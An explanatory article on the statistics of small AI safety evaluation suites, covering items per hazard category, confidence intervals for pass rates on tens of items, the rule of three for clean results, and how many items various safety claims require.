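# Statistical power and sample size for small AI safety evaluation suites

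## Safety evaluation suites and the statistics needed to read them

An AI safety evaluation suite is a set of test prompts or scenarios that developers and outside evaluators use to estimate how often an AI model behaves unsafely. Most well-known suites test large language models, the systems behind chatbots, by sending them requests they should refuse, such as a request for bomb-making instructions or a convincing phishing email. The result is usually a percentage. AI companies publish these percentages when they release a model, and regulators have begun to base decisions on them, as Kaur notes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026).

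Interpreting the percentage takes some statistics, because a suite holds a limited number of requests and users can type anything. A model that refuses 20 out of 20 requests about weapons may comply with the twenty-first. The number of items a suite needs depends heavily on what someone wants to conclude from the results.

### The parts of a suite

Each test prompt or scenario is an item. Items belong to dimensions, which are the kinds of behaviour or hazard that the suite reports separately, such as privacy, hate and self-harm. A judge decides under a written rule whether each of the model's responses is unsafe. The judge may be a person, a classifier or another language model. The score is the share of responses marked unsafe, or the share marked safe.

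AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry association MLCommons, has all of these parts on a large scale (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025). It has a standard that defines 12 hazard categories and what counts as a violation in each, a set of prompts, and an evaluator made of several language models, with people checking a small percentage of the verdicts. The percentage of violating responses determines one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent. Each hazard is graded on its own prompts, and the system as a whole is graded on all of them. The top grade requires a violation rate of no more than 0.1%, which allows one violation in AILuminate's 1,000 prompts per hazard. In a suite with only 20 prompts per hazard, one violation would give a rate of 5%.

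Ghosh and colleagues also list sources of error in the scores. The prompts are only a sample of the endless possible ones, the evaluator misclassifies some responses, and a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. They thought evaluator error was the largest source in their own benchmark. That is plausible with 1,000 prompts per hazard, but with only 20, the scores depend far more on which prompts happen to be chosen.

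### Why suites are small

Few suites come near AILuminate's size. AdvBench and HarmBench, which Kaur calls the most widely cited adversarial benchmarks, have 520 and 400 items. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) introduced StrongREJECT, a 313-item suite for testing techniques that get round a model's refusals. *SimpleSafetyTests* (Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues, 2023) has 100 items.

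| Suite | Items | Dimensions | Items per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 5 | 20 |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 6 | at least 50 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 7 | 22 to 100 |
| AdvBench | 520 | – | – |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 314 | about 18 on average |
| AILuminate v1.0, official set | 12,000 | 12 | 1,000 |

The last column matters more than the total. The HarmBench figures come from *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026), which audited the benchmark category by category. AIR-Bench averages fewer items per risk than SimpleSafetyTests has in each of its five harm areas, because it divides its large total, listed in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026), among many fine-grained risks.

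Good items are slow to write. One author drafted the SimpleSafetyTests prompts, the others revised them over several rounds, and at least three people checked each one. Souly and colleagues kept only distinct prompts that the leading models refused and that a person with internet access could answer well in an hour or less. Having a language model write the prompts is quicker, but the number of prompts can then overstate their variety. Souly and colleagues counted 24 requests for bomb-making instructions among AdvBench's 520 machine-written prompts.

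Grading costs money too. Souly and colleagues spent $2,500 on human ratings for 1,361 responses, each rated by five people, or a little under $2 a response. Automated judges cost less but introduce their own errors.

Agentic items, in which the model uses software tools to complete a multi-step task, cost even more because someone has to build the environment, run the model in it and read or grade a long transcript. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the cost of one evaluation at about $9,500 on PaperBench, in which the model must replicate 20 research papers, and about $5,500 on MLE-Bench, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions. Both benchmarks measure capability, but safety scenarios with real tools and long transcripts have the same kinds of expense. Repeating every run eight times to measure how much the results vary would raise the cost of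 one nine-benchmark leaderboard from about $40,000 to about $320,000.

Evaluators must divide a limited number of items among many hazards. A suite of 240 items split evenly across 12 hazards has 20 items for each.

### An example with 240 items

That suite, with 240 prompts in 12 hazard categories of 20, is the running example. It has as many categories as AILuminate and as many items in each as SimpleSafetyTests. Suppose a model fails 24 of the 240 items, an overall rate of 10%. Each failure moves its category's rate by five percentage points, so no category can show a rate of 1% or 2%, even if that is the true rate. The published SimpleSafetyTests results are equally coarse. GPT-4 without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer can put before a conversation) gave one unsafe response to the 100 prompts, so it scored 5% on scams and fraud and 0% in every other category.

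The example is a partitioned suite, in which each dimension has its own items, so a privacy prompt does not affect the result on hate. In a shared-item suite, the judge scores every item on every dimension. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), an open-source tool for auditing models, works this way. An auditor model starts from short written instructions and plays out scenarios with the model under test, and a judge model scores each transcript on 36 default dimensions. Anthropic released 111 of these instructions with it, and Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, a later version, has more than 170.

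Having a judge score all 240 prompts on all 12 hazards would give each hazard 240 items instead of 20. But a prompt about tax fraud gives a model little occasion for hate speech, so a low rate of hate speech over 240 such prompts means little. Anthropic warns that its own tool's scores are useful for comparing models but rarely in absolute terms, because many of the scenarios are not designed to elicit the behaviour in question. The errors are also correlated, since one strange transcript can raise the scores for deception, self-preservation and several other dimensions at once.

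The number of scores can also overstate how much information a shared-item suite provides. Anthropic's pilot produced 2,775 scores per model on each dimension by running every scenario with five auditors and having five judges grade each transcript. But there were only 111 different scenarios, and scores from the same scenario tend to be correlated, so they carry less information than the same number of independent scores would.

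### Sample, population and error

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) assumes that the questions in an evaluation are drawn at random from an infinite, unseen "super-population" of questions. For the privacy category of the example, the sample is 20 prompts, and the population is all the privacy prompts that the same authors might have written to the same instructions. The failure rate is the probability that the model behaves unsafely on an item from the population, under a stated grading rule. The percentage in the results table estimates that probability.

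Most suites are not random samples, although it is convenient to treat them as such. AILuminate comes closest because MLCommons drew its official prompts at random from a larger pool, but three suppliers wrote nearly all of that pool. SimpleSafetyTests was designed to contain clear-cut, extreme requests, and its results apply to requests of that sort. No formula can extend a suite's results to what real users type. Kaur makes the formal point that, without some further assumption linking test prompts to deployment, a clean result puts no limit on the failure rate in use.

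Within those bounds, a few quantities do most of the work.

The **standard error** is the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate across repeated samples. For independent items graded pass or fail, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate and n is the number of items. An observed rate of 10% has a standard error of 6.7 percentage points on 20 items and 1.9 points on 240. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so twelve times as many items makes it only about three and a half times smaller.

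A **confidence interval** is a range built by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated samples. The common 95% interval runs 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate. For 24 failures in 240 items that gives 6.2% to 13.8%. (With only 20 items this recipe is unreliable.)

The **significance level** of a test, such as a test of whether two models differ, is the probability of finding a difference when there is none. At the customary 5%, about one in 20 comparisons between equally safe models gives a false positive.

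**Power** is the probability that the test detects a difference of a stated size when that difference exists. Evaluators often plan for 80% power, which means a one-in-five chance of missing such a difference.

The **minimum detectable effect** is the smallest true difference that a design detects with a stated power. Miller gives the relation for two models that answer the same items:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

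Here 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power, δ is the difference to be detected, and V is the variance across items of the difference between the two models' scores. Miller's worked example uses V = 1/9 and δ = 3 percentage points, which gives 969 items. If items are graded pass or fail, V = 1/9 means that the models get different grades on roughly one item in nine. With the same V, the 240-item suite has a minimum detectable effect of about 6 points, so a drop in the failure rate from 10% to 7% would go undetected more often than not.

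### The fixed benchmark and the wider population

All of this assumes that the target is the population, but sometimes it is narrower. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-3), distinguish benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on exactly the items in the benchmark, while generalized accuracy is its performance on all potential items similar to those. The same distinction applies to failure rates.

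Suppose models A and B each fail 2 of the 20 privacy items, and the evaluator runs the category several more times. Model A fails the same two items on every run, so its failure rate on these 20 items is exactly 10%. Model B has a one-in-ten chance of failing any item, so its next run may produce no failures or four, and only repeated runs can give a precise estimate of its rate on these items. For model A's failure rate on the wider population of privacy prompts, the standard error is still 6.7 points however often the evaluator repeats the run, because a different 20 prompts might have included none of the kind it fails, or five.

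Miller expresses the variance of a score as the sum of two parts, one from the choice of items and one from the randomness of the responses. Both parts contribute to the variance of an estimate of generalized accuracy, but only the response part contributes when estimating benchmark accuracy, because the items are fixed. Sampling more answers to each item reduces only the response part.

The variation between responses to the same prompt is not negligible. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), researchers collected 20 responses to each prompt from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, using different random seeds and temperature settings (temperature controls how random the output is). A single response disagreed with the majority of the 20 on about 7.5% of prompts.

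The choice of target can change a conclusion. According to NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary of the work, two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The ordinary standard error is valid for generalized accuracy when the items are independent, but too large for benchmark accuracy. The report also fits mixed models, which estimate the difficulty of each item and can narrow the intervals but require more assumptions. A developer who wants to know whether last week's update broke any of 240 known prompts needs only the fixed benchmark. Anyone who says that a model refuses requests for weapons is making a claim about the whole population of such requests, so the stated uncertainty has to include item-sampling error.

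### Four claims, four sample sizes

People use the same table of results to support different claims, which require different numbers of items. The figures below assume that the items are independent and the judge makes no mistakes.

| Claim | Example | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| A bound on one rate | The model fails on fewer than 1% of requests in one category | 299, with no failures |
| A difference between models | The new model fails on 0.5% of requests and the old one on 1% | 3,679 for each model |
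| A verdict on all dimensions | The model fails on fewer than 1% of requests in each of 12 categories | 3,588, with no failures |
| An overall score | The model fails on 10% of all items, give or take 4 points | about 220 |

According to Kaur, a model whose true failure rate is 1% has just under a 5% chance of showing no failures on 299 items. Kaur also calculates that detecting that a new model has halved a 1% rate, with 80% power and a one-sided 5% test, takes more than ten times as many items if each model gets its own sample. A benchmark can therefore be large enough to bound a failure rate but far too small to rank two models. AdvBench has 520 items, well over the 299 needed for the bound, but its power to detect the halving is about 23%.

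In a partitioned suite, each category needs its own items, so a verdict on all twelve takes 12 × 299 = 3,588 items, about fifteen times the size of the example suite. A model that is safe enough in every category then has twelve chances to fail through bad luck. A shared-item suite could in principle need only 299 items, provided that every item gave the model a real opportunity to fail on every dimension.

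The overall score takes the fewest items to estimate, and 240 are enough for a fairly precise estimate. However, it supports only limited conclusions. Stewart and colleagues point out that models with similar overall scores can have very different underlying profiles. In the example, a model that failed two items in each category would have the same 10% overall failure rate as one that failed all 20 items on child exploitation and four others.

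## Error bars for a pass rate measured on tens of items

The usual 95% interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works badly on a category of 20 items, and worst when the model passes nearly all of them. Better formulas are no harder to use. Statisticians usually write them for the pass rate, and subtracting both endpoints from 100% gives the interval for the failure rate.

The usual interval rests on the central limit theorem. The average of many independent pass/fail scores follows roughly a normal (bell-shaped) curve, so the observed rate p̂ lands within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate p in about 95% of samples. A single score has variance p(1 − p), so the standard error depends on p. Nobody knows p, so the recipe puts p̂ in its place:

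p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

This is the Wald interval, or normal approximation. It uses a smooth normal curve in place of the actual distribution of the pass count, and calculates the error as if the observed pass rate were the true one.

Both shortcuts fail on small categories. For 18 passes out of 20, the interval runs from 76.9% to 103.1%. For 20 out of 20, p̂(1 − p̂) is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point at 100%, which would mean that the model never fails. In the SimpleSafetyTests results, GPT-4 without a system prompt would get this single-point interval in four of the five categories. The upper limit also exceeds 100% for any result with one, two or three failures on a suite of 14 or more items, however large the suite.

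Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found both faults in real results from a 20-question test in which models spelled out strings of letters by calling 26 tools, one per letter. (CLT stands for the central limit theorem.)

An upper limit above 100% is easy to spot and cut off, but the interval's low coverage is harder to notice. Coverage is the share of repeated samples in which the interval contains the true value, and it should be 95%. A model with a true pass rate of 95% passes all 20 items in 36% of samples, and in each of those the interval has zero width and misses the true rate. Actual coverage is therefore about 64%. For a model with a true pass rate of 99%, it is about 18%.

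### Three better intervals

The interval that E. B. Wilson published in 1927 avoids putting p̂ in place of p. It contains every value of p that satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in p, whose two solutions are the limits. For k passes in n items, with z = 1.96, they are

(k + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± z/(n + z²) × √(k(n − k)/n + z²/4)

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) explains the centre of the Wilson interval as the pass rate after adding about four imaginary items, half passes and half failures. For 18 passes out of 20, this lowers the centre from 90% to 83.6%. The Agresti–Coull interval is a simplified version that adds two passes and two failures to the real counts, then uses the normal approximation.

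The Clopper–Pearson interval, from 1934, uses exact binomial probabilities. For 18 passes out of 20, the lower limit is the pass rate at which a model would have a 2.5% chance of 18 or more passes, and the upper limit is the rate at which it would have a 2.5% chance of 18 or fewer. Software finds them from the beta distribution, a family of curves over the numbers from 0 to 1. If B(q; a, b) is the point below which a share q of the Beta(a, b) distribution lies, then

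lower limit = B(0.025; k, n − k + 1), upper limit = B(0.975; k + 1, n − k)

If the model passes every item, the upper limit is 100% and the lower one is 0.025^(1/n).

The Beta posterior is a Bayesian interval. It starts from a prior, an assumption about the pass rate before any testing. With a uniform prior, every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely at the start, and after k passes in n items the distribution of the rate is Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1). The interval is the middle 95% of that distribution:

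B(0.025; k + 1, n − k + 1) to B(0.975; k + 1, n − k + 1)

A 95% credible interval has a 95% probability of containing the true pass rate, given the prior and the data. People often mistakenly read confidence intervals the same way.

| Method | 18 of 20 passes | 20 of 20 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 76.9% to 103.1% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 69.9% to 97.2% | 83.9% to 100% |
| Agresti–Coull | 68.4% to 98.2% | 80.6% to 102.7% |
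| Clopper–Pearson | 68.3% to 98.8% | 83.2% to 100% |
| Beta posterior, uniform prior | 69.6% to 97.0% | 83.9% to 99.9% |

For 18 out of 20, the four alternatives have lower limits within two points of one another, and the normal approximation's is about seven points higher. Choosing among the alternatives therefore matters much less than dropping the normal approximation. Agresti–Coull can still overshoot, as it does for 20 out of 20. The Beta interval leaves out 100% even when the model passes everything, because it trims 2.5% from each end. (A clean result usually calls for a one-sided limit, which gives somewhat different numbers.)

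### How often the intervals contain the true rate

Bowyer and colleagues tested the methods on simulated evaluations, where the true pass rate is known. They drew 100 true rates uniformly at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, they generated 200 sets of results with 3, 10, 30 and 100 items each, which makes 80,000 simulated evaluations. They then computed intervals at confidence levels from 80% to 99.5%, counted how many contained the true rate, and repeated the experiment five times with different random seeds.

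At every sample size, the normal approximation's intervals contained the true rate less often than their stated confidence level. Even with 100 items, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson and Beta intervals stayed close to their stated levels at every size, while the Clopper–Pearson intervals were wider than necessary.

The simulation somewhat favours the Beta interval, because it drew the true pass rates from the same uniform distribution that the interval's prior assumes. Bowyer and colleagues checked this by drawing the rates from narrower ranges. The Beta intervals then became too wide in small samples, but this problem shrank fairly quickly as items were added. The uniform distribution is also a poor match for safety suites, because it includes many models that pass about half the time, for which the normal approximation does comparatively well,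 while a commercial model may well refuse 95% or 99% of harmful requests.

Arawjo (2026) tested harsher cases in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*. Arawjo built evalstats, a free Python package that chooses statistical methods automatically, and ran simulations to decide its defaults. The simulations for pass/fail items used 12 true pass rates from 2% to 98%, more than half of them either at most 10% or at least 90%, with 2,000 simulated evaluations for each combination of pass rate and sample size. The average coverage of the 95% intervals was as follows.

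| Items | Normal approximation | Bootstrap | Wilson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 69.1% | 69.4% | 95.6% |
| 30 | 80.3% | 79.7% | 95.9% |
| 50 | 87.5% | 87.8% | 95.2% |
| 80 | 90.1% | 90.4% | 96.0% |
| 100 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 94.6% |

An interval method with good average coverage can still perform badly in particular cases. In the worst combination of settings, the normal approximation interval contained the true rate 16.6% of the time, compared with 90.8% for Wilson and 95.0% for Clopper–Pearson.

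The Wilson interval's coverage can fall below that when the true rate is closer to 0% or 100% than the rates in Arawjo's simulations. Suppose a model's true failure rate is 0.88% and the category has 20 items. A single failure gives a Wilson interval for the failure rate that starts at 0.89%, just above the true rate, so the interval contains the true rate only when the model passes every item, which happens about 84% of the time. The misses all overstate the failure rate, which is the safer direction for a safety claim. Someone who needs guaranteed coverage can use Clopper–Pearson intervals, which were about 10% wider than Wilson's on average in Arawjo's simulations.

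### How many items the normal approximation needs

Miller recommends the normal approximation for evaluations with a large number of questions, without saying how large. Miller's examples include HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164 problems. For 137 passes out of 164, the normal interval is 77.9% to 89.2% and Wilson's is 77.1% to 88.4%, a difference that would rarely affect a decision. For 163 passes, however, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1.8% by the normal approximation and 3.4% by Wilson, so 164 items are too few for the normal approximation when failures are this rare.

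Bowyer and colleagues advise against using the approximation with fewer than a few hundred items. They accept that it works when its assumptions hold, but they deliberately give no exact cutoff because the sample size needed varies from case to case and is hard to know beforehand. They argue that the alternatives are just as easy to compute, do no worse on large benchmarks and do much better on small ones.

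The older statistical literature supports them, and suggests that "a few hundred" may be optimistic for rare failures. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated the exact coverage of the normal interval in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* and found that it varies erratically. With 100 items, coverage is 95.2% for a true rate of 10.6% but 91.1% for a rate of 10.7%. For a true rate of 0.5%, coverage climbs to 94.5% at 591 items, then drops to 79.2% at 592.

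The drop comes from samples with exactly one failure, which make up about 15% of all samples. The interval for one failure just reaches 0.5% with 591 items but falls just short with 592, so all of these samples change from hits to misses.

Textbooks often allow the normal interval when the expected numbers of passes and failures are both at least 5, or at least 10. For a true failure rate of 1%, the rule of five requires 500 items. Brown and colleagues showed that this rule is unreliable. With 40 items and a true pass rate of 50%, the expected counts are 20 passes and 20 failures, which satisfies both versions of the rule, but coverage is only 91.9%. Under the rule of five, worst-case coverage can stay as low as 87.5% no matter how many items there are. For 40 items or fewer, Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval. The Jeffreys interval comes from a Beta posterior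 whose prior puts more weight near 0% and 100%.

Miller's advice suits the large benchmarks it was written for. With thousands of items and a middling score, both sides' methods give nearly the same interval. Arawjo's tests also weaken the case against the approximation somewhat. In small samples drawn from large sets of real benchmark results, the approximation's coverage was 84.9% with 15 items and 94.9% with 100. But there is little reason to risk using it for a safety suite, where failures are meant to be rare. Even the interval for the running example's overall result, 24 failures in 240 items, shifts slightly, from 6.2%–13.8% to 6.8%–14.4% with Wilson.

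Some evaluators have already switched to Wilson intervals. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) uses them because its groups of tasks are fairly small and many of its rates are close to zero. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) proposes them for agents that attempt each task only a few times.

### Why the bootstrap does not help

The bootstrap is a popular way to get an interval without a formula. From 20 results, a computer draws 20 at random with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all, and calculates the pass rate. It repeats this thousands of times and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the pass rates. For 18 passes out of 20, that range is 75% to 100%. For 20 out of 20, every draw contains only passes, so the interval is again a single point at 100%.

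Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the statistic is complicated. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, follows Miller in estimating the variance directly and finds that the results agree with the bootstrap on examples with 164 to 500 questions. In small samples, such agreement doesn't show that the error bars are accurate, because both methods fail in the same way, as Arawjo's nearly identical results for the two show. In tests by Bowyer and colleagues, bootstrap intervals fell short of their nominal coverage even with 10,000 draws per interval.

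Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 items. One variant, the smooth bootstrap, reached 95% coverage on numerical scores, but its intervals became too wide as items were added. For pass rates, Anglin found that adding one imaginary pass and one imaginary failure before resampling brought coverage to 95% or more at all the sample sizes and pass rates shown. This fix is useful mainly for statistics that have no ready formula, since the Wilson interval is simpler for a plain pass rate.

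### Graded scores and very small categories

Some judges rate responses on a scale instead of passing or failing them, and the formulas for pass rates do not apply to an average rating. For samples of up to about 100 items, Arawjo recommends a different interval for each type of data.

| Type of score | One model | Difference between two models on the same items |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Wilson | Bonett–Price |
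| Continuous, from 0 to 1 | Logit-t | Logit-t |
| Rating, such as 1 to 5 | Logit-t | Normal-inverse-gamma |

A logit-t interval stays within the possible range because it is calculated on the log-odds scale and then converted back. On continuous scores, its coverage averaged 95.1% and never fell below 90.4%. The ordinary t interval, which resembles the normal approximation but uses a slightly larger multiplier, averaged 91.4% and fell as low as 37.6%. The Bonett–Price interval adjusts the normal interval for paired pass/fail results. The normal-inverse-gamma interval is Bayesian and uses a weak prior.

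The evalstats package reports no statistics below 15 items. Arawjo says this cutoff was chosen to focus the analysis and is only loosely based on the simulations. The Wilson formula works on smaller samples, and Bowyer and colleagues found good coverage with as few as three items. But three passes out of three give an interval from 44% to 100%, which is almost useless. The categories in the running example have 20 items each, five more than Arawjo's cutoff.

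### Items needed for a given precision

Even a sound method gives a wide interval when the sample is small. The Wilson interval for 18 passes out of 20 extends almost 14 points to either side of its centre. Anglin calculated how many items the Agresti–Coull method needs to give narrower 95% intervals.

| True pass rate | Within 10 points | Within 5 points | Within 2.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 61 | 245 | 983 |
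| 90% | 40 | 145 | 562 |
| 95% | 31 | 93 | 314 |

Halving the width of the error bar takes three to four times as many items. For a model that passes 90% of the time, measuring the pass rate to within 5 points in each of the 12 hazard categories takes 145 items per category, or 1,740 in all. Like the earlier counts, these assume that the items are independent and the judge makes no errors.

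## What a result of no failures shows

Suppose a model passes all 20 privacy prompts in the running example. Its observed failure rate is 0%, but a model that fails one privacy request in eight would also pass all 20 about 7% of the time. A result with no failures can only put an upper limit on the failure rate, and with 20 items that limit is high.

If the items are independent and the true failure rate is p, the probability of no failures in n items is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

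(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in a 1983 article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, giving the rule for samples of more than 30. For 20 items, the rule gives an upper limit of 15%, slightly above the exact limit of 13.9%. Browne's correction in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems: Comments and Replies*, 3/(n + 1.7), gives 13.8%. The difference becomes negligible with larger samples. The upper limit is 1.2% after no failures in 240 items and 0.57%, or about one in 174, after none in 520, the size of AdvBench.

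The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for 20 passes out of 20 has an upper limit of 16.8% on the failure rate. The limit is this high because the method assigns half of the 5% error to the lower limit, which is always zero when there are no failures.

An upper limit on the failure rate is a poor substitute for an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, the article Browne was commenting on, argues that using 95% limits to be cautious can make later decisions worse. If one model passes all 20 of its items and another passes all 240, their limits are 13.9% and 1.2%. These limits differ only because the second model was tested on more items, so they don't show that it is eleven times safer.

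### Passing an unsafe model by luck

If the rule is to pass any model that shows no failures, the probability of false certification is also (1 − p)^n. Kaur calculated the figures below for failure rates of 1% or lower on 520 or more items, and the rest come from the same formula.

| True failure rate | 20 items | 240 | 520 | 2,100 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.2% | <0.1% | <0.1% | <0.1% | <0.1% | <0.1% |
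| 1% | 81.8% | 9.0% | 0.5% | <0.1% | <0.1% | <0.1% |
| 0.1% | 98.0% | 78.7% | 59.4% | 12.2% | <0.1% | <0.1% |
| 0.01% | 99.8% | 97.6% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | <0.1% |
| 0.001% | >99.9% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

A model with a 1% failure rate will show no failures in a category of 20 items about four times in five. To keep the chance of false certification below 5%, a suite needs the 299 items given earlier for a failure rate of 1%, and 2,995 for a rate of 0.1%. Keeping that chance below 1% for a failure rate of 0.1% requires 4,603 items. The largest of the eight suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 items, so none of them can rule out a failure rate of 0.1% by either standard.

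A rule that allows no failures can also reject a good model. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of a 1% limit, passes a 299-item test only 74% of the time. Allowing one failure raises the requirement to 473 items for the same 5% risk of false certification, but the good model then passes 92% of the time. This is usually the better option when evaluators can run the extra 174 items.

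A tester who has seen only passes can stop at any point and apply the formula to the items run so far. Restarting after a failure, however, gives the model more chances to pass by luck. Suppose a developer sees a failure, patches the model and tests it again on 299 new items. If the patch leaves the failure rate at 1%, each attempt has a 5% chance of producing no failures, and the chance that at least one of ten attempts does so is about 40%.

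A fix can introduce a new fault. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) saw only one way to become confident in a fix to safety-critical software, which was to run the software for a long time without a failure from the fix. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, offer an approach that suits repeated patching. They bound the probability that the next output contains a kind of failure that testing has not yet revealed. The bound stays valid however often the developer looks at it and whenever testing stops. It covers less than the rule of three because it leaves out repeats of failures already seen, and it requires a consistent way to decide whether two failures are of the same kind.

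### How far a clean result should change a belief

False certification is the chance that an unsafe model gets a clean result. This differs from the chance that a model with a clean result is unsafe, which also depends on how likely the model was to be unsafe before the test. Kaur connects the two with a likelihood ratio.

The calculation compares two hypotheses. Under the first, the model has an elevated failure rate, p. Under the second, its rate is an acceptable r × p. Kaur mostly uses r = 0.5, because a halving is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. After n clean items, the likelihood ratio is

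Λ = [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]^n

Multiplying the earlier odds of elevated risk by Λ gives the new odds. For rates of 1% and 0.5%, the 20 privacy items give Λ = 0.90, so someone who began at 50% should put the probability of the higher rate at 47%. With no failures on all 240 items, that probability falls to 23%. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, 520 clean items lower it only to 44%.

To find how many items a given change of belief requires, set Λ equal to a threshold τ and solve for n:

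n = ln τ / ln[(1 − p)/(1 − rp)] ≈ −ln τ / [p(1 − r)]

| Clean items needed to divide the odds by | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | p = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The right row depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Kaur derives τ = 1/(L × O), where releasing an unsafe model is L times as bad as delaying a safe one, and O is the odds of elevated risk before the test. A regulator who considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a delay and starts from even odds needs the bottom row. If the regulator already thinks that nine models in ten are safe, about 480 items are enough at p = 1%. People who choose different values of L or O can therefore reasonably disagree about release after the same clean result.

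The number of items needed also depends on r, the acceptable failure rate. Distinguishing a 1% failure rate from 0.5% is difficult because a model with either rate often passes a short test. Dividing the odds by ten takes 458 items if r is 0.5%, but 255 if r is 0.1%. An evaluator should choose the two rates before testing, since choosing them afterwards can make the same clean result look stronger or weaker.

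### Where benchmarks run out

Someone has to pay for the items, so Kaur sets a ceiling, N, on the number of independent items that a benchmark could feasibly have. The lowest rate at which a clean result can still reach the threshold is then

p_min ≈ −ln τ / [N(1 − r)]

It follows that for any failure rate above p_min, a feasible number of items without a failure is enough, and the evaluator can calculate that number before starting, while for rates below p_min no feasible number is enough. With a maximum of 100,000 items, r = 0.5 and a standard that only requires the odds to halve, p_min is about 0.0014%, or one failure in 72,000. If the odds must fall by a factor of ten, p_min rises to about one in 22,000.

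Kaur does not claim that any particular hazard lies below the boundary. The true failure rates for requests about chemical or biological weapons, for instance, are disputed and mostly unmeasured. The boundary also depends on the judge. A stricter judge that flags borderline responses produces a higher failure rate, which takes fewer items to rule out, but the result then covers borderline responses as well as dangerous ones.

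Kaur also works out when one failure is stronger evidence than none. With exactly one failure in n items, the likelihood ratio is (1/r) × [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]^(n − 1). At p = 0.1% and 520 items it is 1.54, whereas a clean result gives 0.77. The failure raises the odds by 54% and the clean result lowers them by 23%. The two carry equal weight at a rate of about

p = ln(1/r) / [2n(1 − r)]

which is 0.13% for 520 items and 0.29% for 240. Below that rate a single failure is the stronger evidence, and above it a clean result is.

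With 520 items, a clean result outweighs a failure that points the other way only when p is between the crossing rate of 0.13% and twice that rate, 0.27%. At 0.27%, a single failure is no evidence either way, and at higher rates it favours the safer hypothesis, because a worse model would have failed more often. At p = 1%, for example, a clean result divides the odds of elevated risk by about 14, and a single failure divides them by about 7. Whether a model can produce a certain harmful output at all is a separate question. One reproduced example is close to conclusive evidence that it can, but a clean result is almost no evidence that it can't if the behaviour is rare.

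Kaur acknowledges the argument's limits. The mathematics is elementary, and its core is the bound from 1983. The calculations use only the size of each benchmark, and the failure rates are assumptions based on sparse published estimates. An evaluator can use the formulas to work out which claims a design could support, but not which column of the table a real model belongs in.

### What counts as one trial

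A fixed set of prompts needs many items because safe and unsafe models both respond safely to most of them. If the worse model has a failure rate of 0.1%, it still responds safely to about 999 prompts in 1,000. A test that separates safe models from unsafe ones more sharply needs fewer repetitions.

Kaur describes a test by the probability q₁ that it produces a failure in an unsafe model and the probability q₀ that it does so in an acceptable one. After n clean runs, meaning runs without a failure, the likelihood ratio of unsafe to acceptable is [(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]^n. In a skilled red-teaming campaign, experts adapt their requests to the model's answers. If such a campaign has q₁ = 90% and q₀ = 10%, one clean campaign divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. A fixed benchmark with q₁ = 0.1% and q₀ = 0.05% per prompt needs about 4,400 clean prompts to reduce the odds as much.

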